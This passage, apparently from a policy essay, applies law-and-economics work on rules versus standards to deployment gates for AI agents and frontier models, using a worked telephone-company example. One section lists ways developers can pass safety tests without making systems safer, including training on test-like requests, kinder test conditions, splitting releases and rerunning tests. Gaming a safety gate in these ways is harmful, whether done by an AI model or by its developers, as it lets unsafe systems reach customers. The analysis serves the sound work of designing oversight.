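Diver expects policymakers to prefer flexible or intricate criteria where misclassification does especially serious harm. He cites the US Supreme Court's concern about rigid death-penalty statutes, which he attributes to the gravity of a wrongful execution. The terrible error there is over-inclusion, meaning that the statute condemns someone it should spare, and a court that can consider anything in the defendant's favour has more chances to avoid it. At a deployment gate, the terrible error is usually to let a dangerous system through. Extra discretion helps prevent this if reviewers use it to find reasons to refuse, but they could also use it to justify approval.

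### When people aim for the gap

Developers can see the criterion and change what they submit, but the table holds the 100 expansions fixed.

The tax scholar David Weisbach made this problem central to the choice between rules and standards in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). A simple rule may give the right answer for nearly all current transactions and the wrong answer for a few unusual ones. In most areas of law, lawmakers could reasonably tolerate a rare mistake. But in tax, people choose their transactions partly for the tax result, so they switch to the unusual ones, and the rare mistake becomes common.

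Company distributions are an example. Shareholders owe tax on the whole of a dividend. Suppose that a rule treats a share buyback as a sale, so they owe tax only on their profit. That is sensible if a shareholder is leaving. But if a company has two owners with 100 shares each and buys ten from each, both still own half the company and have cash in hand, just as after a dividend. The rule gives every company that wants to pay a dividend a reason to buy back shares this way, which few companies would have had before.

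A drafter can estimate ordinary poor fit, but not avoidance, by applying the rule to past cases, as in the trial with 30 old agents. The developers of those agents hadn't seen the rule, so the trial can't show how many future agents will fall into its gaps. The better developers understand the rule, the less reliably its past error rate predicts its future one.

Avoidance also affects the two kinds of error differently. Where a rule is over-inclusive and would block a harmless expansion, teams with safe agents will adjust them to pass. This wastes some work but reduces the number of safe expansions blocked. Teams with unsafe agents have a reason to look for places where the rule is under-inclusive and would let them through. They can exploit only errors they can predict, so if the review panel's two misses came from a tired reviewer and a lost email, no team could plan on a similar miss.

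In the example, the limit stopped nine of the ten unsafe expansions. Suppose the teams behind four of those nine find ways to pass the test without making their agents any safer, and nothing else changes. The limit now allows five unsafe expansions, so its total loss is 5H + 18D. The panel is better whenever R is less than 3H + 13D. A very large H therefore makes the panel the better choice, whereas previously it favoured the limit. This assumes that nobody learns to manipulate the panel, which favours the panel, because teams can also learn what impresses reviewers.

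Diver expects transparent rules to discourage evasion, because an inspector can more easily catch people who break a rule and try to hide it if the rule is clear. This doesn't conflict with Weisbach's argument, which concerns taxpayers who obey the rule to the letter and have nothing to hide. A precise limit may therefore reduce evasion and increase avoidance at the same time.

### Which measures a developer can shift

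For an AI system, the main question is whether a developer can change the measured quantity by doing something that leaves the people affected just as badly off. Many of the quantities that are easiest to write into a rule fail this test:

- A developer can train or adjust a system on requests that resemble a known test. The score rises, but the system may be no safer with other requests.
- It can test the system under kinder conditions than it will meet in service, for example with clearer instructions, more computing time per request or an extra checking step.
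- It can split an expansion. If a release to more than 10,000 customers needs review, the company can make two releases to 6,000.
- It can move an action into another category. If the agent may not issue refunds above $500, it might issue two refunds of $300, or call the payment a goodwill credit.

Repeating a test can also get an agent past the limit, because results depend partly on luck. Suppose an agent makes serious errors at a true rate of four per 1,000 requests, twice what the company's limit seems to permit. If the errors are independent, the agent will still make two or fewer, and so pass, in about 24% of tests of 1,000 requests. A team that runs the test three times on fresh requests and submits the best result has about a 56% chance of passing. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers routinely make a small change, run the test again and keep the version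 that passes.

Limits on what the system can do are harder to manipulate. If the company's payment software lets the agent move no more than $2,000 a day, the cap limits the loss regardless of the developer's motives or the agent's score. A requirement that a human approve every irreversible action works the same way, provided the human really checks. Customers' actual losses are also hard to manipulate without helping customers, but they are known only after the decision. Companies can still get around some of these measures, for example by running five agents with a $2,000 cap each.

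Drafters can respond to avoidance by closing each gap as they find it, but each repair makes the rule longer. Weisbach favoured adding a standard instead, although tax lawyers call it an anti-abuse rule. It lets the authorities disregard a transaction that complies with the wording of the tax code but defeats its purpose. The basic rules can then stay simple, because unusual transactions that exploit their gaps are no longer profitable and so stay rare.

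American tax law generally lets only the government use this kind of override. The government may argue that a share buyback was really a dividend, but a taxpayer who paid a dividend can't normally argue afterwards that it was really a buyback. The telephone company could similarly allow its panel to refuse an agent that made no more than two errors, if its team seems to have exploited the test, but forbid the panel to approve an agent that made more than two. Teams that fail would keep most of the rule's certainty, but teams that pass would have to guess how the panel will use its discretion.

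### How much effort a vague test produces

Economists have found that vague laws can make people too careless as well as too cautious. The article usually cited for this is *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee 1986). *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, sets out the mathematics using a variable for how much risk an actor takes. This section reverses this variable and uses effort, which is easier here.

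Suppose the telephone company spends x on making its agent safe. Greater effort reduces the expected harm to customers, H(x). If customers sue, a court will decide whether the effort was reasonable, and if not, the company must pay for all the harm. P(x) is the chance that the court finds the effort deficient. The company chooses x to minimise

x + P(x)·H(x)

whereas the best effort for everyone together minimises x + H(x). The next table gives invented figures in thousands of dollars. The last three columns show what each level of effort costs the company, including the damages it should expect to pay. Under the clear test, it knows that the court requires an effort of 200. Under the vague tests it knows only the chances in brackets.

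| Effort | Expected harm | Effort plus harm | Clear test | Slightly vague test | Very vague test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 (100%) | 480 (60%) |
| 100 | 480 | 580 | 580 | 556 (95%) | **364** (55%) |
| 200 | 360 | **560** | **200** | 380 (50%) | 380 (50%) |
| 300 | 300 | 600 | 300 | **315** (5%) | 435 (45%) |
| 400 | 270 | 670 | 400 | 400 (0%) | 508 (40%) |

When the test is clear, the company spends 200, which is the best amount. When the test is slightly vague, it overspends, at 300, because the extra 100 reduces the chance of a deficient finding from 50% to 5%. When the test is very vague, it spends only 100, because more effort would hardly change the court's decision and the company has a good chance of paying nothing however little it does.

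Both vague tests are centred on the right answer, so at an effort of 200 the court is as likely to find for the company as against it. Calfee and Craswell show that mistakes in both directions generally don't cancel out, although some earlier writers had suggested they would.

The reason becomes clearer if the company starts at the best effort, which we can call x\*, and considers spending one dollar less. It saves the dollar. Customers suffer one dollar more of harm (at the best effort, a dollar of effort prevents exactly a dollar of harm), but the company expects to pay only a fraction P of it. Against this, the chance of paying for all the harm goes up by some small amount s. The company's net gain from the cut is therefore

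1 − P(x\*) − s·H(x\*)

If this is positive, the company does too little, and if it is negative, too much. The first part, 1 − P, is the familiar incentive to do too little when a company might get away with it. The second part, s·H, is large when a little extra effort makes a big difference to the verdict. In the slightly vague case, s·H is about 0.0045 × 360, or 1.6, which is more than the first part's 0.5, so the company does too much. In the very vague case, it is 0.0005 × 360, or about 0.2, which is less than 0.5, so the company does too little.

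Calfee and Craswell's result depends on how courts calculate damages. If a court charges a careless company only for the harm that proper care would have prevented, a slight shortfall in care costs the company almost nothing. A little extra care then no longer saves it from a large bill, so uncertainty can only produce too little care. Calfee and Craswell also assume that the company is indifferent to risk. Under full damages, a company that dislikes risk will take more care than their model predicts.

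Calfee and Craswell show that when the law is vague and courts award full damages, people may already be taking too much care. When they are, the best penalty multiplier is less than one. It can therefore be a mistake to follow the common recommendation to raise penalties when some offenders escape, for example by doubling the fine if half get away.

### The same model at a gate

A refused expansion delays the company, and its loss from the delay doesn't depend on how much harm the agent would have done. The company then minimises x + P(x)·K, where K is that fixed loss. This is Calfee and Craswell's case of a constant fine. Suppose K is 500 and the chances of refusal are the same as in the table. Under the slightly vague test, the company again spends 300. Under the very vague test, it spends nothing and accepts a 60% chance of refusal, at an expected cost of 300. Each extra 100 spent would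 reduce that chance by only five percentage points, saving 25 in expected losses.

So "acceptable risk" can be a reasonable criterion if the teams have a fairly good idea of what the reviewers will accept, but can be harmful otherwise. Korobkin compares two standards for a manufacturer that wants to dump waste in a landfill near houses. If the law permits disposal where "reasonable", the manufacturer may have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. If the law permits whatever is commercially reasonable, the manufacturer can look at what others in the business do, which may be even easier than learning a complex rule. A company's teams could likewise learn a good deal from a file of past decisions.

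A rule can produce the same uncertainty if the measurement is noisy. Calfee and Craswell note that a clear standard with random errors in measuring conduct has the same marginal effects on incentives as a vague standard. The company's limit of two errors is clear, but a team can't be sure whether its agent will pass. An agent with a true rate of one error per 1,000 requests fails about 8% of the time, while one with a rate of two fails 32% of the time and one with a rate of three fails 58%. If the company used 10,000 requests and allowed 20 errors, an agent with a true rate of one per 1,000 would almost always pass, and one with a true rate of four would almost always fail. A longer test is one way to reduce the uncertainty, and it also gives teams less to gain from repeated attempts.

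However, Johnston (1991) argues in *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process* that an uncertain bright-line rule creates different incentives from an open-ended balancing test. At the account agent's gate, an agent with 50 errors is sure to fail, so the outcome is uncertain only for agents near the limit. Under a balancing test, a team might hope to get even a very poor agent approved by arguing persuasively for its benefits.

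Firms tend to lose from uncertainty, whether it leads them to make more effort or less. In the table, the company's best choice costs it 200 under the clear test, 315 under the slightly vague one and 364 under the very vague one. Baker and Raskolnikov explain in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that adjusting its effort doesn't help a firm much because it had already chosen the best level. A small change brings only a tiny gain, while the greater chance of official disapproval is a direct loss. Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) ties this result to targeted enforcement, where larger departures from the law are more likely to bring a case.

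Baker and Raskolnikov use the argument to explain why large companies lobby for clear rules and will even accept less favourable ones to get them. With the invented figures, a clear test that demanded an effort of 300 would cost the company 300, less than the 315 it bears under a slightly vague test centred on 200. A company may therefore ask its regulator for a definite limit even if that limit is strict.

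The level of uncertainty may also change as people gain experience. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article on how firms respond to unclear law, concludes that firms tend to take more compliant positions when uncertainty is lower, but that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. A regulator can counter that decline by clarifying the law or by repeating that it remains unclear. The second option is consistent with the first half of the table, where some doubt about the test led to extra care.

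One of the corrections Calfee and Craswell discuss is raising or lowering the stated standard to offset the distortion. If a vague test makes people overcautious, for example, a lawmaker could announce a slightly more lenient one. This usually moves behaviour in the intended direction, but under full damages, tightening the standard can make careless actors even more careless. Also, nobody knows much about how a change in wording affects the spread of actual decisions.

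Another correction in the working paper is impractical for courts but could suit a deployment gate. Someone who falls short of the standard pays for the extra harm, and someone who exceeds it receives a payment for the harm avoided. Liability then doesn't jump at the standard, and uncertainty about where the standard lies doesn't affect anyone's effort. Calfee and Craswell note that every actor would have to come to court, including those who had done nothing wrong. Every team already has to go through a deployment gate, so this drawback wouldn't apply there. The company could base the size of an expansion on the strength of the evidence, perhaps allowing 1,000 customers for a fair result and 20,000 for an excellent one. It would have to choose the steps carefully, but a team would gain something from each improvement, and its expansion would no longer depend entirely on guessing one threshold.

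### What the developer knows about its own costs

The model of effort leaves out a possible advantage of vagueness. If the reviewers wait before setting the requirement, they may learn from what people do in the meantime.

*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) considers a regulator that must decide how much capital banks should hold. More capital makes the banking system safer, but it is expensive for some banks and cheap for others, and only the bank knows its own costs. The regulator wants a higher requirement when costs are lower, but it must set the same requirement for all banks in a category.

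With a rule, the regulator has to set the capital requirement based on its initial beliefs. With a standard, it tells the banks to take due care, watches how much capital they raise, and then announces what due care requires. Banks that raised too little must raise more, which costs more than raising it at the start, and banks that raised too much have wasted money. But the regulator may be able to infer the banks' costs from how much they raised. The standard becomes more attractive as the regulator's uncertainty increases.

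The inference works best with many small banks, because none of them can affect the final requirement by its own choice, so each has little reason to pretend. A single large bank knows that its choice will influence what the regulator demands, and it can deliberately do too little.

For example, suppose a safeguard for the account agent, such as an independent check on every refund, would save customers 10 (in any unit of money). Building it in from the start costs the telephone company 6, but an outside regulator, dealing with this company alone, thinks the cost might be 14. Adding the safeguard after the agent is finished costs an extra 5.

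Under a standard, the company leaves the safeguard out. Even if the regulator guesses that the original cost was only 6, adding the safeguard later would cost 11 and save 10, so a regulator that cares about total costs and benefits won't require it. The company has saved 6 and the customers have lost 10. Under a rule announced beforehand, the company would have built the safeguard, for a net gain of 4. If the true cost had been 14, the rule would have produced a net loss of 4. With these figures, the regulator should announce the rule if it thinks the low cost is more likely than the high one.

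The rule works only if the company believes the regulator will enforce it. Kotowski and colleagues assume that it will, because an agency may suffer in other ways if it fails to enforce rules it has announced. If the regulator grants an exemption whenever a late change looks expensive, developers will treat the rule as a standard and build accordingly. The same problem can arise inside a company. A review panel that first sees an agent a week before its advertised launch will find almost any major change too costly to demand.

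The model leaves out drafting costs, avoidance and the effects of uncertainty on effort, so it can't show which form is better overall. It also assumes the regulator knows how much good the safeguard would do. At a gate for a new kind of AI agent, the reviewers may be less sure of the benefit than the developer is of the cost, and they would learn little about the benefit by watching the developer's choices.

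### Self-serving readings

The analysis so far has assumed that the company knows the true chance that a court or a panel will find its effort deficient. Korobkin's behavioural analysis drops this sort of assumption. Among the biases that may affect rules and standards differently, he lists self-serving bias, people's tendency to judge unclear questions in their own favour. People who have spent a year building an agent are likely to find its risks acceptable if the standard is "acceptable risk", but a limit of two errors leaves them little room to judge in their own favour.

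The bias can sometimes help. Under the slightly vague test in the table, the company spent 300 when the best effort was 200. Suppose its managers overestimate the court's leniency by the equivalent of 100 of effort. They think spending 200 leaves only a 5% chance that the court will find the company's effort deficient, when the true chance is 50%. The company then spends 200, because its optimism exactly cancels its excess caution. But if the managers overestimate the court's leniency by 200, the company spends only 100, and the chance of a deficient finding is 95%.

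Early refusals would correct the mistake if the company came before the court or the panel often enough. A team that faces the gate only once, with its first agent, gets no such correction before the decision. A panel from outside the team would read the standard without the same stake in the answer, but it may share the team's bias if it reports to the manager who wants the launch.

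## What the theory predicts for AI gates

Most of the theory so far assumes a lawmaker who wants to minimize the total cost to society. At a deployment gate, the developer may write the criterion, decide whether its own system meets it, and earn the revenue if the system passes.

Many bodies, including common-law courts, both write and apply their own criteria. The judge Richard Posner (2010), in *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)*, sees efficiency gains in courts doing both, but a judge has no share in the profits of the company that wins.

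A developer that does have a stake may still choose the wrong form of criterion, even if it calculates correctly. In the earlier comparison over 100 expansions, the score limit was better than the review panel once the loss from an unsafe release exceeded 4,000 hours of work. Suppose the true loss is 20,000 hours, but customers bear nine-tenths of it and never recover it. The developer counts only 2,000 hours, so it chooses the panel, although the limit would be better for the developer and its customers combined.

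The legal models also measure harm in money, because that is what a court can order someone to pay. But some harms can't be undone or paid for. Posner's examples include death, disability and the loss of species, and he calls economists' estimates of such costs crude approximations at best. If a gate prevents the harm, there is no need to price it afterwards, but somebody still has to decide roughly how much prevention is worthwhile.

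Finally, reviewers at a gate often have no precedents to follow, because companies, unlike courts, can keep their decisions private. With precedent, the telephone company's four kinds of expansion took 400 extra hours under a standard. If five companies each face the same four kinds and can't see each other's decisions, they need 2,000 hours in total, while one shared rule would take 1,000. Even a company's own past decisions may concern a model it has since replaced.

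### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

A gate is unnecessary if the prospect of paying for harm already makes developers careful enough. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983 working paper, published as a journal article in 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability is enough: whether the private parties or the regulator know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and how much liability and regulation each cost to run.

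A developer usually knows its own system better than an official does, which often favours liability. Running costs may favour it too, because lawsuits arise only after harm, while a regulator has to check everybody. Each lawsuit is expensive, though. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) cites estimates that getting a dollar to a victim costs a dollar or more in legal and other expenses.

The other two considerations can make liability much too weak. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how. A party spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident. An accident does harm h, the party has assets y, and q is the probability that somebody sues. Society wants the party to minimise x + p(x)·h, but the party minimises

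x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

because it pays only if somebody sues, and never more than it owns.

Suppose a start-up has $20 million in assets, its AI agent could do $100 million of harm, and there is a 50% chance it would be sued for that harm. The start-up will behave as though the harm were only $10 million. A safeguard that costs $1 million and cuts the chance of the accident from 3% to 1% would prevent $2 million of expected harm, but it would save the start-up only $200,000, so the start-up leaves it out.

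Doubling the damages to make up for the missing lawsuits would achieve nothing here, because the start-up couldn't pay the original award in full.

Posner points out that liability is least likely to deter the worst harms, because those are the most likely to exceed what the injurer can pay. He imagines that the threat of lawsuits prevents 99% of building collapses while criminal punishment prevents only 10% of drug offences. The few remaining collapses might still do more damage than all the remaining drug offences, which would justify building codes.

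The telephone company can afford to pay for wrong refunds, so liability should work fairly well for most of what its account agent does. It would work less well for an error that costs 50,000 customers three dollars each, since few would sue over that amount. It would do very little about a general-purpose model that helped someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. The damages could exceed the assets of even a large developer, and the victims might never learn which model the attacker used.

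Another weakness of negligence law, the most common form of liability, is that courts consider how careful an injurer was but usually ignore how much of the activity it carried out. Suppose that with proper care the account agent still causes $500 of expected harm for every 1,000 customers. Going from 1,000 customers to a million raises the expected harm to $500,000, but a company that took proper care owes none of it. Strict liability, under which the company pays however careful it was, would give it a reason to consider scale, as would a gate that requires a review of each increase in users.

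Regulation is also flawed in Shavell's model, because the regulator can't see how much harm each party might do and so demands the same care from all of them. That is too much for the safest parties and too little for the most dangerous. Shavell finds that using regulation and liability together is often better than using either alone. The regulator can then set a lower minimum, because the more dangerous parties will exceed it for fear of being sued. But if the threat of lawsuits is too weak to push anyone past the minimum, the minimum should be as strict as it would be without liability.

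The telephone company's gate could reasonably set a modest minimum and leave the rest to the courts. A gate for a model that could cause more harm than the liable company could pay for can't rely on the courts in the same way. A gate reviewer has one advantage over Shavell's regulator because she can examine the particular system. But Posner warns that this kind of licensing can make compliance costs soar, and that valuable permits attract bribes.

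### Five predictions

The cost models and these differences between courts and gates lead to five predictions, which the evidence could bear out or contradict.

**1. Rules suit frequent, similar expansions, and standards suit rare, dissimilar ones.** The drafters of a rule work out its content once, while reviewers applying a standard must repeat that work for each new kind of expansion. The thirtieth rollout of the account agent to another region should therefore be checked against a written limit, while reviewers should use their judgment on the first agent that can change a customer's bank details.

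This prediction would be undermined if companies with many near-identical expansions found case-by-case judgement cheaper than a rule and no less accurate, or if detailed rules written for one unusual expansion fit it as well as a panel's judgement. A survey showing that busy gates tend to use rules would be much weaker evidence, because drafters might have absorbed the same theory or copied each other, and the survey wouldn't measure how many unsafe systems got through.

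**2. A criterion should be less specific the shorter its useful life is relative to the interval between expansions.** As in the break-even calculation, the right level of detail depends on how many expansions each version of the criterion will govern. If a criterion lasts two years and the company expands every six months, each version governs four expansions. If it lasts three months and the company expands every week, each version governs 13. The second criterion deserves more detail even though it goes out of date eight times as fast, provided that it can be redrafted quickly.

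The ratio of expansions to versions would be the wrong thing to look at if well-drafted criteria became vaguer whenever the technology sped up, regardless of how many expansions each version governed. The prediction would also fail if very detailed criteria were regularly worth the effort of drafting for only one or two expansions.

Redrafting a rule with a new threshold may not be enough if the quantity it measures stops tracking the risk, because the drafters would then need a different measure. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes this argument about training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A regulator could keep raising a compute threshold, but it would still become a worse proxy for risk if developers got more of their improvements from other sources, such as giving a model longer to work on each question.

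**3. Fixed limits on measures that developers can adjust encourage avoidance.** A developer that knows the limit will look for the easiest way to get under it, which may not make anyone safer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this with training compute, partly because nobody has settled how to count it. Training runs often crash and restart from a saved point, so whoever writes the definition has to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. They also have to decide whether to include the computation used to produce artificial training data, along with many similar questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan think companies may have an incentive to exploit the answers and keep their models just below the limit.

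They would rather decide which developers to regulate by looking at the whole company, for example at its annual spending on AI research and development. A company should find that harder to adjust, since spending less on research generally means doing less of it, although the company could try to book some of the spending under another heading.

If an unusual number of systems fall just on the permitted side of a limit, developers may be avoiding the rule, or they may have honestly improved their systems until they passed. Telling these apart requires comparing what happens after release. The prediction is wrong if systems that barely pass an adjustable test are as safe in use as their scores suggest, even though their developers knew the limit and had strong reason to get around it.

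**4. Decision-makers come to use discretion in their own interest unless an outsider reviews their decisions.** A developer that profits from release will tend to read "acceptable risk" generously. Posner observes that when it is unclear what a standard requires, it is hard to tell whether the person applying it is competent and honest, whereas anyone can check whether a reviewer counted more than two errors. A developer can also protect itself against its own later temptations by fixing a limit before it knows what a particular launch will be worth.

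An official who is blamed for every accident but not for delaying useful systems will probably drift towards refusal rather than approval. An outsider helps only if its interests differ from the decision-maker's, and an auditor that the developer pays and can replace may not meet that condition.

One could test this prediction by giving the same files to reviewers with a stake in the release and to reviewers without one. If both groups approved the same systems, that would count against the prediction. So would an unsupervised panel that kept refusing equally risky systems at the same rate even as commercial pressure on it rose.

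**5. Criteria become more specific as practice matures.** Reviewers accumulate decisions that they can turn into rules. Drafters learn which measurements predict harm, which makes rules easier to write. Rules also last longer once test methods change less often.

This is the weakest of the five predictions. The choice between a rule and a standard depends on the cost of drafting relative to the cost of judging, and experience lowers both. There is also at least one important counterexample. American regulation of nuclear power, as Schuett and colleagues describe it, began with concrete rules developed by in-house experts, which regulators later modified in light of a more principle-based approach. So the prediction can describe a tendency at most, and it would be wrong even about that if other fields usually developed as nuclear regulation did.

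Anyone testing this prediction also has to measure maturity separately from specificity. If a field counts as mature only when it has detailed rules, the prediction can't be false. A better measure of maturity would be how long test methods stay in use.

### Principles first or rules now

People who accept most of this reasoning still give opposite advice about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Schuett and colleagues want governments to begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to "an acceptable level", and to move towards rules as practices develop and regulators gain expertise. In the meantime, developers who want to deploy a new system might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Independent parties would test models and audit the company, and some regulators might work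 permanently in its offices. A few requirements could be rules from the start, such as a list of the information that developers must report.

They base this advice on seven assumptions. The table's right-hand column shows how each one affects the choice between rules and standards.

| Assumption | Main reason they give | Part in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | New systems bring new risks | Detailed rules would soon go out of date |
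| Many safety practices are still new | No best practice exists yet for testing dangerous capabilities | Rules might require the wrong things |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | They have the researchers, the money and full access to the models | Rules might discourage better methods |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Markets reward them for spending too little on safety | Someone must watch them |
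| Regulators lack expertise and information | Most of the expertise is in industry | Developers should do the work of finding methods |
| Regulators can assess practices more easily than they can write detailed rules | They have or will soon have some of the expertise, and can ask outside experts | Review under a principle is workable |
| Developers can cope with uncertainty | They are few and very large | A vague duty won't ruin them |

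Much of the argument rests on the first two assumptions. If risks change quickly and nobody yet knows which practices reduce them, a rule is hard to write and soon goes out of date. That makes rules a poor choice now, but it doesn't show that principles would be better, because a principle that nobody can enforce leaves the developer to decide what is acceptable. The argument therefore depends most on the sixth assumption, that regulators can judge a developer's safety case even though they can't write the rules themselves.

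That assumption is plausible, since people can often recognise a bad argument without being able to produce a good one. But it is hard to reconcile with the fifth assumption. Regulators who know much less than the developer may not notice what a safety case leaves out. Schuett and colleagues recognise this danger, so they want governments to build expertise urgently. If governments don't, developers could end up regulating themselves under this approach, with more paperwork to complete.

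The remaining assumptions matter less. Developers could still invent safety practices under a rule that sets a result and leaves the method open. Their ability to cope with uncertainty answers an objection to principles but isn't a reason to prefer them. Schuett and colleagues admit that developers' poor incentives could favour either rules or principles. Companies that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may need rules, but they may also game those rules. These two effects are the third and fourth predictions, and their relative size is an empirical question.

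Schuett and colleagues say a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if adequate safety measures already existed and policymakers could write them down, if outsiders such as academics could match developers at inventing new ones, and if legal certainty were a key aim. They don't think this is the case today, though they expect it could change.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants a mandatory federal regime now. Its case in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* rests mainly on developers' behavior. ARI claims that over the past two years each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them, with no external requirement to stop it. ARI concludes that companies that might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind them, although their technical knowledge should inform the people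 who do.

ARI also distrusts unbounded discretion in government. By its account, Trump administration officials in effect limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. It wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a deployment, and penalties that don't depend on "political whims". This is the fourth prediction applied to officials instead of developers.

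But ARI's "rules-based" regime isn't made of rules in Kaplow's sense. Its minimum conditions require a developer whose model has dangerous capabilities to put "adequate safeguards" in place, but they don't define in advance what is adequate, so someone would still have to decide that. They do specify who decides. Government sets and enforces the requirements, independent assessors check compliance, and government does the assessing itself until a private market for it develops. ARI and Schuett and colleagues are closer on that point than their slogans suggest, since both want outsiders to test models and check developers' claims.

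ARI would also keep ordinary liability, so a developer that complied with the federal regime could still be sued. That fits Shavell's case for using regulation and liability together, at least for harms that a developer could afford to pay for.

A third recommendation applies Kaplow's frequency argument to AI in general. Park (2023) argues in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* that rules make sense because AI is becoming part of ordinary life, so people will apply the law very often. Someone should therefore pay once to clarify the terms, before companies around the world each pay lawyers to interpret them. Park counts 230 uses of "appropriate" and 284 of "relevant" in the May 2024 text of the European Union's AI Act, under which fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue.

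Park accepts that a statute that names particular technologies will go out of date, and that legislators may therefore have to write principles instead. The numbers would go into industry standards and other "soft" law, which are easier to revise. This is a sensible division of labour, but it only moves the drafting problem to a standards committee, which still has to know what to measure.

Park disagrees with Schuett and colleagues less than it seems, because they are counting different companies. Park's argument for shared rules is strong for customer-service agents, since thousands of companies may release agents that raise much the same questions. Schuett and colleagues limit their proposal to the few companies that release frontier models, where each new model may raise new questions. Kaplow's model has different implications for the two groups because n is different.

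For frontier models, the main disagreement is between ARI and Schuett et al. It depends on a few facts, including whether anyone yet knows enough about safety practices to write requirements that would reduce the risk, and how loosely developers will interpret a general duty when someone is watching them. ARI's examples come from commitments that developers set for themselves, so they are better evidence against self-regulation than against principles under close oversight.

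It remains unclear whether regulators can judge a safety case reliably, but this would be fairly easy to start testing. Several teams of independent experts could separately assess the same safety cases, some containing a serious flaw planted by the organisers. If the teams usually agreed and found the flaws, regulators could start with principles before the rules were written. If the teams disagreed or missed the flaws, a general duty would provide little protection, and even a crude rule might be better.

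## What controlled experiments show

A court or company normally decides a case under one criterion, so nobody can see how the case would have been decided under another. An experimenter can give some people a rule and others a standard, with the same facts, and compare what they do. The experiments below concern legal disputes rather than AI releases.

### Obeying a vague law

Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, tested how writing a law as a rule or a standard affects people's willingness to obey it. The two forms had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about social norms. Their effects differed only in interaction with social norms.

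This is evidence against the worry that people always behave worse under a vague law. It also fits Korobkin's suggestion that rules and standards differ in how well they signal what a community expects.

At a real gate, teams nearly always know something about what other teams do. If everyone at the telephone company knows that the last four agents were released after one afternoon of testing, "acceptable risk" may come to mean an afternoon of testing. Teams might be more likely to keep to a limit of two errors, unless they also hear that nobody enforces it. However, Feldman and Harel studied compliance with legal norms, and engineers preparing a product for review may respond differently.

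### Federal judges and a car accident

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 American federal judges 50 minutes and realistic materials to decide a fictitious car accident case. The accident happened in one state, but both parties lived in another, so the judges had to choose which state's law applied.

Some judges decided the case as if they sat in Wyoming, where a rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. The others decided it as if they sat in South Dakota, where a standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the parties' shared home state. They also varied whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and which party seemed more sympathetic. This produced eight versions of the case, each with seven or eight judges if they divided the judges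 evenly.

According to a summary of the journal version, Klerman and Spamann (2024) found that judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule and less than 50% under the standard. The gap is large but uncertain, because with only about 30 judges in each group, its margin of error is roughly 23 percentage points either way. In a draft, Klerman and Spamann (2021) claimed "stronger evidence that rules constrain more than standards", but the published abstract describes the evidence as "at best weak".

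The low score under the standard is also hard to interpret. In a blog summary, Spamann and Klerman (2023) report that the judges who should have applied the standard tended to choose the accident state anyway. They may have been applying the old rule out of habit, in which case we can learn little from the experiment about how people use discretion. Reviewers at the telephone company might likewise keep counting errors if the company replaced its limit of two errors with "acceptable risk".

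Nearly a quarter of the judges departed from even the clear rule. According to the 2021 draft, many judges awarded full compensation when the law seemed to require a cap. Counting errors in a test is easier than working out which state's law applies, so a rule at a deployment gate would probably constrain reviewers more than the clear rule constrained these judges. But reviewers would still have to agree on which errors were serious.

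The judges did not favour the more sympathetic party, although an earlier, smaller experiment had found that sympathy mattered a great deal. In that earlier experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 31 federal judges to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the defendants. Law professors surveyed for the study had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

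In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but not the defendant's characteristics. Anyone who read only those reasons would have misjudged what had affected the decisions. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers favour well-liked teams should therefore not rely on the reviewers' reports. It could instead remove the team's name from some files and compare the verdicts.

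### Judging after the harm

People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Korobkin discusses this bias alongside self-serving bias.

Suppose a telephone company could add an independent check on changes to customers' bank details for $50,000. Without the check, there is a 1% chance of a fraud that costs customers $2 million. The check would prevent $20,000 of expected harm, so the company reasonably leaves it out. If the fraud then happens, a jury that knows about it may think the chance had been 5%. By that estimate, the check was worth $100,000 and the company was negligent. If the law had instead set a limit on test errors, the jury would only have had to count the errors, and knowing about the fraud wouldn't have changed the count.

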